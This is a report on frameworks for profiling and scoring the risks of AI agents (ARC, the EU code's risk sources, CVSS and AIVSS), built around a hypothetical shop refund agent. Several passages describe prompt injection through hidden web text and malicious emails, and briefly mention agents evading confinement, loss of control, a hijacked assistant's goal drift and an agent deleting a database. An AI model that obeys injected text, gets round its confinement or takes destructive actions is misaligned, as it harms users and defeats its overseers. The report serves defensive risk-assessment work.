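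A system's autonomy can also exceed its capability or fall short of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that one system may have broad permissions but perform poorly on long tasks, while another is highly capable but closely supervised. The second situation seems to be common. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of research by the AI company Anthropic, reports that agents in real use have far less autonomy than capability tests suggest they could handle. For a shop, a system with broad permissions and poor performance is more worrying. Zheng and colleagues' ceiling is meant to rule this out, but it works only if the capability assessment is right.

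Capability still matters when permission is low, because restrictions on an agent work only as far as they are enforced. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note a concern among safety researchers that highly capable agents could get around the measures meant to confine them.

### Seven dimensions of a risk

Chin describes risks instead of systems, and applies seven dimensions to six catastrophic risks. Three dimensions describe the cause. Intent is whether anyone intends the harm, competency is whether the AI does harm by succeeding at something unwanted or by failing at something wanted, and entity is whether a human, an AI or both bring it about. Two describe the path to harm. Polarity is whether the harm comes from one agent or from interactions among several, and linearity is whether the path is a simple chain or involves feedback loops and cascades. The last two describe the effects. Reach is whether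 the effects stay with those directly involved in the activity, and order is whether they are direct or follow from an earlier effect, as when mass unemployment leads to political instability.

Chin then lists measures for the values on each dimension:

| Dimension | Value and measures | Other value and measures |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional: check who the customers are, detect misuse, secure the model | Unintentional: improve accountability, analyse why incidents happened |
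| Competency | Competent: evaluate capabilities | Incompetent: make the AI trustworthy |
| Entity | Human: evaluate capabilities | AI: develop non-agentic systems, make agents' activity visible |
| Polarity | Single-agent: none of its own | Multi-agent: map interactions, model threats across agents |
| Linearity | Linear: traditional risk management | Non-linear: methods that analyse the whole system |
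| Reach | Internalized: none of its own | Externalized: assess impacts on others, design better incentives |
| Order | First-order: none of its own | Second-order: evaluate effects in the real world |

Entity has a third value, for humans and AI together, which points to frameworks for collaboration. The measures vary a lot in usefulness. A company can act on "check who the customers are", but "make the AI trustworthy" gives it little guidance on what to do.

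This method is useful because a measure for one risk can carry over to another with the same value. Chin codes both cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as intentional, so customer checks are relevant to both. The swindler's email to the refund agent is intentional too, although a shop can't vet everyone who writes to it. The payment into an old account is unintentional, which suggests finding out why the agent relied on a stale record.

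Chin's full profile of CBRN risk is intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, internalized and first-order. "Internalized" is a strange value, because Chin defines it as consequences mostly confined to people or organisations directly involved in the activity. If someone uses a model to help build a biological weapon, the people involved are the attacker and perhaps the model's developer, and most of the victims would have had no dealings with either. Yet Chin classifies the environmental damage from data centres as "externalized" because third parties suffer.

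Reach would largely repeat intent if an attack's victims counted as part of the activity because the attacker aims at them, while pollution's victims counted as bystanders. This defence of the coding also fails for another of Chin's risks, a sudden loss of control over a superintelligent AI. Chin codes its reach as internalized too, although the consequence is human extinction and the AI need not intend it.

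Coding CBRN risk as "internalized" has a practical drawback, because that value points to no measures of its own. "Externalized" would have pointed to impact assessments and better incentives. Incentives matter for CBRN risk because a developer who would bear little of the harm from an attack has less reason to pay for safeguards. Most of the guidance is unaffected, however, because the error is in only one vector and the other six values still point to customer checks, model security and capability evaluations.

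Chin also codes gradual loss of control inconsistently. In this risk, people slowly lose influence as AI spreads through society. Chin codes both its competency and its order as "variable" in the detailed account, but as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, but even with the dimensions fixed, an assessor may assign different values to the same risk.

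### Can the dimensions be measured?

Systems pose the same difficulty. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) find Engin and Hand's approach appealing as a concept, but argue that it only works if someone can accurately quantify the dimensions and set the thresholds, and that both are "hard to operationalize". Their own Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework starts from a list of what an agent can do.

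Engin and Hand argue that measurement theory offers established methods for constructing measures of authority, autonomy and accountability for AI systems, even though these are not physical quantities like height or weight. They point out that gross domestic product, inflation and unemployment aren't physical quantities either. Statisticians construct these figures from many components, and governments base major decisions on them.

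The comparison with GDP shows that a constructed measure can be useful, but not that anyone has constructed one for authority. Statisticians can add haircuts to steel in GDP because market prices give them a common unit, and countries follow shared accounting rules. Assessors have no comparable way to decide how much an override button should count against control of a budget. Engin and Hand also cite credit scores, which lenders can check against who repays. An authority score would need similar evidence, perhaps from incident records, but Engin and Hand collect no data and concede that validated measures are work for the future. As one starting point, they suggest adapting the Autonomy Preference Index, which is a poor fit because it is a questionnaire about how far patients want to take part in medical decisions, not how independently anyone acts.

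Even a component that is easy to count can be ambiguous. Suppose the shop handles 100 refunds a week, of which 90 average 50 dollars and 10 average 600 dollars. Under the new rule the agent decides 90% of refunds alone, but these make up only 43% of the money refunded (4,500 of 10,500 dollars). Engin and Hand's "proportion of decisions" would be 90%, while an accountant might prefer to use 43%.

Lassiter and Bent list a simpler measure, the human intervention rate, which is how often a supervisor has to approve, undo or correct something. At the shop it would fall from 100% of refunds to about 10%. But the rate also depends on how attentive the supervisors are, so it can rise even when a system is given more autonomy. Digital Watch reports that as users of Anthropic's coding agent came to trust it and gave it more autonomy, they also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual.

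The ARC framework has the same problem, because its users also rely on judgement when they rate the impact and likelihood of each risk on five-point scales. A specific event, such as an agent making an unauthorised payment, is probably easier to rate than something as abstract as authority. But Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that neither framework has been evaluated empirically, so this comparison is a guess.

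Their objection is strong against a single score for authority or accountability, but much weaker against a profile written in plain words and natural units. For example, the shop can record that an agent "pays up to 200 dollars without approval" without a theory of measurement, and an outsider can check this against the payment system.

### The refund agent before and after

A profile of the agent might combine the two published sets with the attributes they leave out. The grades are judgements, and another assessor could reasonably assign different ones.

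| Vector | Staff approve every refund | Agent pays up to 200 dollars alone |
|---|---|---|
| Decision authority | Staff decide; the agent recommends | The agent decides small refunds, staff decide larger ones |
| Process autonomy | Works alone until it has a draft, then stops | Completes small refunds without stopping |
| Accountability configuration | An employee has approved each payment | No employee has approved the small ones |
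| Autonomy | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.2 | E.3 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.2 |
| Generality | G.2 | G.2 |
| Capability | Can read emails, look up accounts and work out refunds | The same |
| Exposure to strangers' text | Reads customers' emails | The same |
| Access to data | Sees account records | The same |

The move from A.3 to A.4 fits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions well. Before the change, the agent did most of the work but needed a person to make the critical decision. Afterwards, it does everything alone when the refund is small. The efficacy grade is less certain. E.2 is a minor impact through people, and E.3 treats a direct payment as though it were physical because no column fits it better.

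The agent now has the same autonomy grade as the Waymo car, because both work alone within limits and hand over to people when a case falls outside them. Their grades for efficacy and goal complexity differ. The agent's grades would be the same whether its limit were 100 dollars or 300 dollars, so the shop can't use them to choose the limit.

Some scales can't describe the new arrangement with one value. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on which a system is "human-in-the-loop" if it acts only with approval and "human-out-of-the-loop" if it acts entirely alone. The refund agent is now human-in-the-loop for large refunds and human-out-of-the-loop for small ones. The shop would have to record a separate value for each, because an average wouldn't describe how the agent handles either.

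The shop changed one setting, but five entries in the table changed as a result, so counting the changed entries would overstate how different the agent has become. The permission itself, written in dollars, is more informative. It limits each refund but not the total, so 50 wrongly paid refunds of 200 dollars would cost the shop 10,000 dollars without any employee having approved one.

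## How vectors connect design choices to controls

A company can look up its duties from its system's risk tier, but the tier doesn't show what to change in the system. The main argument for vectors is that many of them are design choices, so an assessor who finds a worrying value has also found something an engineer can change. Most attributes in the refund agent's profile are design choices, such as which records it sees and how much it may pay out on its own. Other vectors are outside an engineer's control, such as a swindler's intent, which falls under one of Chin's dimensions.

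Khoo and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure in their ARC framework. Two of the three work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Singapore's national framework for AI agents refers organisations to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* uses "capability" in an unusual sense, to mean an action together with the tool or resource that enables it. An agent has the capability to search only if it has both a search tool and a network connection. Permission also counts, so an agent that can open a computer's command line but isn't allowed to run commands lacks the capability to run them. When the shop let its agent pay small refunds, the agent therefore gained a capability in ARC's sense, although Zheng and colleagues would call the change a new permission.

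### From element to control

An assessor who uses ARC works through five steps:

1. **Element.** The assessor lists what the system consists of. *Components* are the language model, its tools, its instructions and its memory. *Design* covers how several agents work together, who has access to what, and how people monitor the system. *Capabilities* are 13 kinds of action, such as planning, searching the internet, making payments and running code.
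2. **Failure mode.** For each element, the assessor considers three ways to fail. The agent itself may perform badly, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool or resource may malfunction.
3. **Hazard.** The assessor then asks what the failure could lead to. ARC has four security hazards, such as stolen data, and five safety hazards, such as discriminatory content.
4. **Register entry.** A plausible combination of element, failure mode and hazard becomes an entry in a risk register, the organisation's reference list.
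5. **Control.** Each entry comes with recommended measures that make the failure less likely or limit its impact.

Khoo and colleagues use "hazard" for the result of a failure, which is closer to an "event" or "consequence" in the safety standards.

With 20 elements, 3 failure modes and 9 hazards, there are 540 possible combinations. Many make no sense, and Khoo and colleagues give the example of a tool malfunction in an agent's instructions. They suggest keeping only risks that academic research or real cases support. This keeps the register short but favours failures that have already happened. The current version of GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* has 46 risks and 88 controls. Of these risks, 18 come from components and design and apply to every agent. The other 28 depend on capabilities, so an agent that can do little has a shorter list.

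Controls have three levels. Organisations must adopt Level 0 ("cardinal") controls as written and should adopt or adapt Level 1 ("standard") controls. Level 2 ("best practice") controls are recommendations for high-risk systems. GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* says Level 0 controls cannot be waived, but the agency's *For AI Developers* recommends that teams either comply with a control or explain why they haven't, and makes no exception for Level 0.

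Letting the refund agent pay on its own adds two more risks from the register: payments outside the agent's authority and leaked payment credentials. One of the register's controls for transactions requires explicit confirmation before every payment, which is roughly the step the shop has just removed for small refunds. Another lets the agent only propose transactions, while a separate program carries them out. Both are Level 1, so the shop could adapt them. Ordinary software could check each proposed refund against the order and the limit before paying, which would keep most of the speed the shop wanted.

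ARC records most capabilities only as present or absent, so an ARC profile is less detailed than one that gives dollar amounts. The size of the refund agent's limit matters only later, when someone rates how bad a wrong payment would be. But "can make payments" is still a capability that an engineer can remove.

### Prompt injection through a malicious website

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, so that the system follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose a research agent is comparing kettles for a customer, and one web page contains an instruction for AI systems to recommend a particular brand, written in white text on a white background. A human visitor doesn't see the instruction, but the agent reads it.

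In ARC, the element behind this risk is a capability, internet and search access. The failure mode is external manipulation. Khoo and colleagues link the risk to all nine hazards, because what happens next depends on what the attacker wants and what else the agent can do. They recommend three controls:

- **Input guardrails** (Level 0) check incoming text for signs of an attack, which makes a successful injection less likely.
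- **Escape filtering** (Level 1) neutralises characters or markers in a web page that could make its text look like part of the agent's own instructions.
- **Structured retrieval** (Level 0) means getting results from a search service in fixed fields, such as title and summary, instead of copying whole pages. The agent then reads less text that an attacker could have written.

On its controls page, GovTech Singapore replaces escape filtering, one of its three controls for prompt injection, with a preference for results from verified, high-quality websites. This looks like a numbering mistake, because the preference clearly addresses the next risk in the register, unreliable websites. GovTech Singapore's developer guide lists it under that risk and keeps the original three controls for prompt injection. Such errors matter because the links between risks and controls are the most useful part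 of a register like this, and a developer who relied on the controls page could miss escape filtering.

Even all three controls together leave some risk. Khoo and colleagues warn that guardrails trained on past attacks may not recognise new ones. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* describes a Singapore test programme in which testers exposed agents to web content, such as advertisements, that could contain malicious instructions. These instructions could trick the agents into treating harmful actions as part of their task. One agent sometimes went to other, potentially malicious sites because it mistook text on a page for an instruction.

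A stricter approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and design the agent so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger a consequential action. GovTech Singapore's *Why ARC* summarises this principle from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who propose six design patterns for agents. The refund agent roughly met this standard while staff approved every payment, but it no longer does, because a stranger's email can now trigger a payment of up to 200 dollars.

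The shop could meet the standard again without bringing staff back. One part of the system would read the email and pass on only an order number. Ordinary software would then decide from the shop's records whether a refund was due, and pay it to the card the customer had used. A fraudster could still lie about a broken kettle, but couldn't instruct the agent to send money to a new account.

### A research agent and a coding agent

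Khoo and colleagues apply ARC to two hypothetical systems. *Researcher* takes a question, searches the web and writes a report. *Vibe Coder* lets people without technical training describe a simple web app, then writes and runs the code and installs the app in a test environment. For each risk that applies, the assessor rates impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. A risk is "relevant", and requires controls, only if both ratings reach minimums the organisation has set.

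| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 | 7 |
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum impact | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum likelihood | 4 | 3 |
| Relevant risks | 10 | 25 |
| Controls required | 17 | Many more, but no figure given |

Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that the coding agent's count is higher partly because its hypothetical owner is more cautious and sets a lower minimum for likelihood. The higher count therefore doesn't show that the agent's design makes it two and a half times as risky.

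An appendix rates the research agent's risks, and none of them combines an impact of 3 or more with a likelihood of exactly 3. The coding agent's lower minimum would therefore not have added any risks to the research agent's count. The different minimums could have affected only the coding agent's count, and readers can't tell by how much because the paper rates just one of the coding agent's risks.

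The counts are also doubtful. The coding agent supposedly has 48 applicable risks, but the whole register has only 46. The main text lists ten relevant risks for the research agent, but the appendix marks only nine, and some of the ten risk numbers don't exist in the published register. The main text probably uses an earlier, longer version. Under the published register, 28 risks would apply to the research agent and 37 to the coding agent. The coding agent still has more, as one would expect, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

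Khoo and colleagues rate only one risk for the coding agent, which is that it overwrites or deletes database tables or files. They give it 3 for impact, because the app stays in a test environment, and 4 for likelihood, because a coding tool from the company Replit once wiped a customer's database. Yet they also describe such failures as relatively rare and hard to reproduce, which seems closer to a 2. With a likelihood of 2, the team would not have had to address the risk.

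Separate minimums can also exclude very serious risks. Under the research agent's rule, a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 is not relevant because it misses the minimum for likelihood, while a risk with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 is relevant. So the team has to address a likely moderate harm but can ignore a somewhat less likely catastrophe, which seems backwards. GovTech Singapore used a different rule for a fact-checking system that colleagues at the agency actually built. The assessors multiplied the two ratings and kept every risk that scored above 9, so the first risk would have been kept with a score of 15.

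The fact checker, a system of six agents, better illustrates how a design choice affects risk. Its assessors considered 35 risks and kept six. They rated the deletion of database tables or files at 1 for both impact and likelihood because the system can only read its databases. The same risk scored 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood in the coding agent, which has to change files to do its job. The fact checker's developers had almost eliminated the risk by withholding write access, before anyone chose a control from the register.

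Khoo and colleagues leave empirical validation to future work, so there is little evidence yet that the procedure makes agents safer. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes software that automates much of the assessment. A language model reads an agent's description or code and suggests capabilities and ratings for people to correct. In a small internal trial on real systems, participants rated its accuracy at 4.4 out of 5, and all agreed that it cut assessment time by more than half.

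These opinions come from colleagues of the tool's developers, and they concern the assessments, not whether the controls prevented harm. One participant noticed that the tool had missed a capability of his system. This kind of error is serious in ARC because the assessment then leaves out every risk attached to the missed capability, along with the controls for those risks. The same happens if a developer forgets to declare a capability.

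### Four risks and 37 sources in the EU's code

ARC is for organisations that build agents on top of existing models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is for companies that develop the most capable models, and its safety chapter combines a short list of categories with a long list of vectors. The code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a provider that follows it complies with the matching parts of the AI Act (CSET, 2025). The experts who led the drafting assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

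The categories are four "specified systemic risks", which every provider has to assess whatever its model is like:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps to cause attacks or accidents with such materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
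- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The vectors are in an appendix on risk sources. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* treats "model capabilities, model propensities, model affordances, and contextual factors" as "non-exhaustive, potential systemic risk sources". It lists 37 of them in three groups:

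- **Capabilities** (14) are what the model can do. Examples are "offensive cyber capabilities" and "capabilities to evade human oversight".
- **Propensities** (10) are "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". Examples are "discriminatory bias" and "lack of performance reliability".
- **Affordances and other sources** (13) concern how someone has set the model up and where it operates. Examples are "access to tools" and "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)".

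The code lists "capabilities to use tools" and "access to tools" separately, while ARC treats them as one capability. The code's version better fits the difference between capability and permission.

Suppose a company is about to release a new chatbot model. It first lists dangers under five types of risk: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. One of the code's examples is harm to public mental health. The company then examines which sources could cause this harm. Its model might be very persuasive (a capability), tend to mislead people (a propensity) and have millions of users (which the code lists with the affordances).

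Next, the company decides whether the risk is systemic. To qualify, the risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. If older and weaker chatbots do the same harm, the company could argue that the risk fails the first condition. If the risk qualifies, the company writes a scenario that connects the sources to the harm, for example one in which a user with paranoid beliefs talks to the model every night and the model invents evidence for those beliefs.

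The company then tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm is. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards or restrict the release, and then assess the model again. The company must also analyse the four specified risks in this way, even if it doubts that its model poses them.

ARC's register connects each element to particular risks. The code has no such table, so the connection depends on the scenarios that each provider writes. A good scenario can combine several sources of risk, which is hard to do in a register with one element per entry. But two providers with very similar models could write different scenarios and look for different dangers. The four specified risks limit this freedom. For example, every provider has to consider biological weapons, even if it hasn't imagined how its model might help to make them.

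The two lists also overlap. "Offensive cyber capabilities" is a source and "cyber offence" is a risk, so naming the source adds little information. The sources are more informative for loss of control, which the code relates to several of them, including misalignment with human intent, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. A company that had only the category "loss of control" would know much less about what to test.

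### Data, model or application

Once a company has connected a risk to its sources, it can often intervene in several places. It can change the data a model learns from, the model itself, or the application around the model. The European Commission gives examples of each: filtering training data, training a model to refuse certain requests, and monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. A provider can also limit access, for instance by admitting only vetted users at first.

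The best place for a control depends on the harm. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the application with the weakest filters, or download an openly available model and run it without any. Filters in one application do little to prevent this, so measures in the data or the model are more useful. These measures can also remove knowledge that is useful for medicine, so the code encourages providers to develop more precise methods, though it acknowledges that these take more effort. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, where an attacker may be able to reach it with clever prompts or further training.

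Almost all the useful controls against a mistaken refund are in the application. The application can check the shop's records to see whether a particular customer returned a kettle last Tuesday, which a model couldn't learn from its training data. The shop also can't retrain the model it rents. ARC's controls for the language model reflect this position, and mostly involve choosing a trustworthy model, testing several before deployment, logging what the model does and requiring approval for high-impact actions.

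Prompt injection is worth addressing in both the model and the application. A model's developer can train it to ignore instructions in web pages, which helps every application that uses the model. This training will sometimes fail, and only whoever builds the application can limit what happens then, because the model's developer doesn't know whether a customer will connect the model to a search engine or to a bank account.

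### Harms with no single design cause

ARC works best when something goes wrong in one identifiable part of a system. Every entry in the register needs an element and a failure mode, and all three failure modes involve a fault or an attack, but some harms involve neither. Suppose the shop instructs its agent to refuse refunds unless customers send a photo of the damage. The agent follows the rule correctly, no tool breaks and nobody attacks it, but blind customers get fewer refunds than everyone else. An assessor might notice this under discriminatory decisions, which ARC lists among its hazards, but would struggle to say which part had failed, because the cause is a shop policy that would be just as unfair if employees applied it.

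In other cases, an improvement in one part causes a problem in another. If the shop switches to a better model, the agent will draft fewer bad refunds, but the staff who approve large refunds may stop reading them carefully, which would make the rare remaining mistakes more likely to get through. Whether customers end up better off depends on both the model and the staff, so assessing the model or the approval process alone would not show whether they do. GovTech Singapore mentions human factors, such as configuration mistakes, but as a source of residual risk, the risk that remains after a team has applied its controls.

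The code goes further, including as sources of risk the vulnerability of the social or ecological environment that a model might affect and the balance between attackers and defenders. These vectors help explain the risk and belong in its description, but a model's developer can't change them. Connecting a vector to a control is even harder when a harm arises between several organisations, each of which controls only part of the system.

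Combinations of capabilities are a different problem, because each capability is a design choice that isn't dangerous alone. The refund agent reads emails from strangers and sees account records. If the shop also lets it answer customers directly, a scammer could send an email telling it to reply with another customer's address. The attack would fail if the agent lacked any one of these three capabilities.

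Khoo and colleagues call such dangers "combinatorial risks" and count them as residual. Listing them all in a register would be hard, because ARC's 13 capabilities form 78 pairs and 286 groups of three, compared with 28 entries for single capabilities. Some combinations get attention indirectly. For example, an assessor who rates the impact of prompt injection has to consider what a hijacked agent could do, which depends on its other capabilities. But the assessor still has to think of the right combination, and a register should make that easier.

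An engineer can prevent many of these attacks without a complete list, because removing one capability blocks every combination that includes it. The shop probably can't stop its agent from reading emails, and it may want the agent to answer them. But it could give the agent only the record of the customer who is writing, so that the agent has nobody else's address to reveal.

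## How profiles become scores, tiers and decisions

After the shop records in a profile that its refund agent reads strangers' emails and pays up to 200 dollars on its own, someone still has to decide whether this calls for a daily spending cap, an extra check or nothing. An organisation that wants to make such decisions consistently needs a rule that turns profiles into actions, and most rules first produce a score or a tier.

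In mathematical terms, a tier system is a function. If V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ are the sets of possible values on n vectors, the function

T : V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ → {low, medium, high}

gives each profile one label. Three vectors with three values each make 27 profiles, so at least one of the three labels has to cover nine or more of them. Nobody can work back from the label to the profile, which is why the refund agent's tier under the AI Act revealed nothing about its new spending limit.

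This loss does no harm if every profile under a label calls for the same action. For example, a rule that every agent able to move money must keep a payment log doesn't need to account for how much each agent moves, but a rule about staff approval does.

### Averages, maxima and combinations

Suppose an assessor grades two agents from 0 to 1 on exposure to strangers' text, access to private records and ability to send messages. Agent A gets (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) and agent B gets (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). A weighted average multiplies each value by a weight, where the weights sum to 1, and adds the results. A maximum takes the highest value. A combination rule applies when several conditions hold together, such as all three values being at least 0.3.

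| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Which looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | Neither |
| Average, weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.4 | A |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.4 | A |
| Flag if all three are at least 0.3 | No flag | Flag | B |

The right rule depends on how the harm comes about. Suppose each grade is the probability that one safeguard fails, and the failures are independent. Tricking the agent by email into revealing another customer's address requires all three safeguards to fail. The probability of that is 1.8% for agent A (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) and 6.4% for agent B (0.4³). If any single failure is enough to cause harm, A becomes the riskier agent, with a probability of 92.8% (1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8) compared with 78.4% for B (1 − 0.6³).

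Averaging is defensible when the values measure amounts of the same thing and the harms add up. For example, a shop that sets money aside for fraud, mistaken refunds and broken equipment should add the expected losses in dollars. Averaging is much harder to defend when a good value can't compensate for a bad one. Strict limits on which records an agent can see, for instance, don't make it safe to let the agent spend without limit.

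A maximum suits cases in which one bad value is enough for unacceptable harm. appliedAI used this rule when it gave each startup the class of its riskiest use case. The rule requires the scales to be comparable, so that 0.9 for data access is about as bad as 0.9 for spending, but it doesn't require equal steps along each scale. However, it ignores everything below the highest value, so (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) is no worse than (0.9, 0, 0), and a company that fixes two of its three problems keeps the same score.

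Combination rules fit dangers that arise only when several attributes occur together. They are also the most flexible, because an assessor can write any rule for a finite set of profiles as a table with one row per profile. But someone has to fill in the table, and ten vectors with three values each would need 59,049 rows unless the assessor groups profiles.

Carmakers already use a table like this. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, describes how the car-safety standard ISO 26262 grades a hazard by severity, exposure and how well a driver could control it. A hazard gets the strictest safety level, D, only if all three are at their worst. The inputs are less clear than the table itself. The standard's examples separate situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year" from those an average driver meets once a month or more, and a situation met six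 times a year could arguably belong to either group. Krisper estimates that moving from level D to level C halves the development effort, so a borderline judgement can greatly change the amount of work required.

### From a CVSS vector string to a label

CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate software flaws, combines a detailed profile with a single score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification by an international association of security teams, gives an example of a version 4.0 vector string that begins like this:

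`CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N`

After the version number, each slash introduces one metric and its value, and the full string has eleven metrics. The first five describe the attack, which comes over a network (AV:N), is not complex (AC:L), needs no special conditions (AT:N), requires high privileges (PR:H) and needs no action by another user (UI:N). The next three give the effects on the vulnerable system, which are a limited loss of confidentiality (VC:L) and integrity (VI:L) and no loss of availability (VA:N). The last three show that other systems suffer none of these losses (SC:N, SI:N and SA:N). All eleven metrics are mandatory and their order is fixed, so software can read the string.

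These metrics allow 104,976 strings, but the scores run from 0.0 to 10.0 in tenths, so there are at most 101 of them. FIRST then sorts the scores into five labels: none, low, medium, high and critical. Many flaws with different strings therefore share a score, but anyone who has the strings can still see how the flaws differ.

The scores are based on expert judgment more than on a weighted average. Counting the optional metrics for current threats and the local environment, there are about 15 million possible vectors. FIRST sorted them into 270 sets of comparable severity, asked experts to compare vectors that represented the sets, and used their answers to rank the sets. Experts then chose the boundaries between labels so that the labels would stay compatible with the previous version. FIRST then spread the sets over the scores available within each label, with small adjustments for differences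 inside a set. An 8.0 therefore means more severe than a 4.0 in the experts' view, but it doesn't mean twice as severe.

The groupings behind these sets depend on combinations, and one of them combines the attack route, the privileges required and the user's involvement. In *CVSS v4*, CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, leaves out the numbers and uses a chain of decision tables that leads directly to a severity label. That may be enough for a team that only has to decide which flaws to fix this week.

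### A score for AI agents

CVSS rates flaws in software without accounting for whether the software can act on its own. OWASP, a software security non-profit, developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to include how much an agent's freedom and tools add to a flaw's severity. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

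The assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score, then grades the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. A grade of 0.5 means the agent falls between the two descriptions in the table.

| Factor | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad tools with high authority |
| Language | Takes only structured input | Plain-language prompts drive its plans and tools |
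| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its environment drive decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same output | Varies widely, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on other roles while running |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents |
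| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Changes its tools or control flow, or writes and runs code |

Two formulas then produce the score:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The defaults are 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1 for the mitigation factor.

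In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers without setting off any alarm. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1. The assistant gets 1 for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, 0.5 for autonomy and 0 for the rest, which adds up to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 4.98, which raises the final score to 7.1 and the label from "low" to "high".

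When the uplift is much larger than the original score, as it is here, OWASP advises developers to restrict the agent, for instance by shortening its memory, before fixing the flaw itself. Developers need the list of factors to follow this advice, because they couldn't tell from the 7.1 alone that memory was part of the problem.

### What justifies the weights

AIVSS gives all ten factors equal weight, which is itself a choice. OWASP considers some factors more important for certain risks. For goal manipulation, it names language, autonomy, non-determinism and context. If the formula averaged only those four, the assistant would score 8.8 instead of 7.1.

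The grades matter as much as the weights. OWASP gives the assistant 1 for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goal. But OWASP's own descriptions give 1 to agents that can alter their tools or control flow or write and run code, and 0.5 to agents that can change only their own instructions. With 0.5, the assistant would score 6.7 and be labelled "medium".

Averaging the factors can also let harmless values hide dangerous ones. A second agent with the same CVSS score of 2.1 might get 1 for autonomy, tools and identity and 0 for everything else. It would score 4.4, well below the 7.1 of an assistant with no tools. In practice, powerful tools would probably raise the CVSS score too, since an attacker could do more damage with them, and this would correct part of the error.

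A single factor can have little effect on the final score. When the shop stops requiring staff approval for small refunds, the refund agent's autonomy factor rises from 0 to 1, which adds about 0.5 to the final score for a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0. The increase would be the same if the limit for refunds without approval were 20,000 dollars instead of 200, unless the assessor also changed the CVSS score.

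The formula also pushes scores together near the top of the scale. The flaws in OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four labels from low to critical. Their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven are labeled critical and three high. High scores are expected because OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks. Still, a team with ten problems and time to fix three would learn more from the CVSS scores and the factors than from the final label.

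OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores across several flaws, because the scores are *ordinal*, meaning that they give an order but the steps between them aren't equal. The same objection applies to the AIVSS formula itself. It adds ten factors as though the step from 0 to 0.5 meant the same for memory as for tools, and it subtracts a CVSS score, which is itself based on a ranking, from 10. Krisper makes this criticism of risk scoring in general. People multiply the 3 and the 2 that stand for "high" and "moderate", although the words themselves can't be multiplied.

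One way to justify weights is by expert judgement. *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, from the US standards agency NIST, compared an older CVSS equation with the closest set of scores that agreed completely with the recorded opinions of CVSS's maintainers. The equation's scores differed from that set by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most, so the equation summarises those experts' opinions faithfully. The comparison didn't test whether higher scores go with more actual damage.

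AIVSS has less support so far. It multiplies a score by 0.67 when safeguards are strong, which lowers the score by about a third. OWASP calls this figure a "provisional anchor", set by consensus among the designers, and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their safeguards work.

Weights can also come from data on outcomes, but a good prediction isn't always a good basis for a decision. Krisper describes a scheme that Austria's employment service introduced in 2018 to estimate people's chances of finding work. Its designers derived the weights from historical data, and women received lower scores than men. Those weights may have described the labour market correctly, including its discrimination, but their accuracy doesn't determine whether an official should treat a woman's application differently because of them.

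### How coarse scales misrank risks

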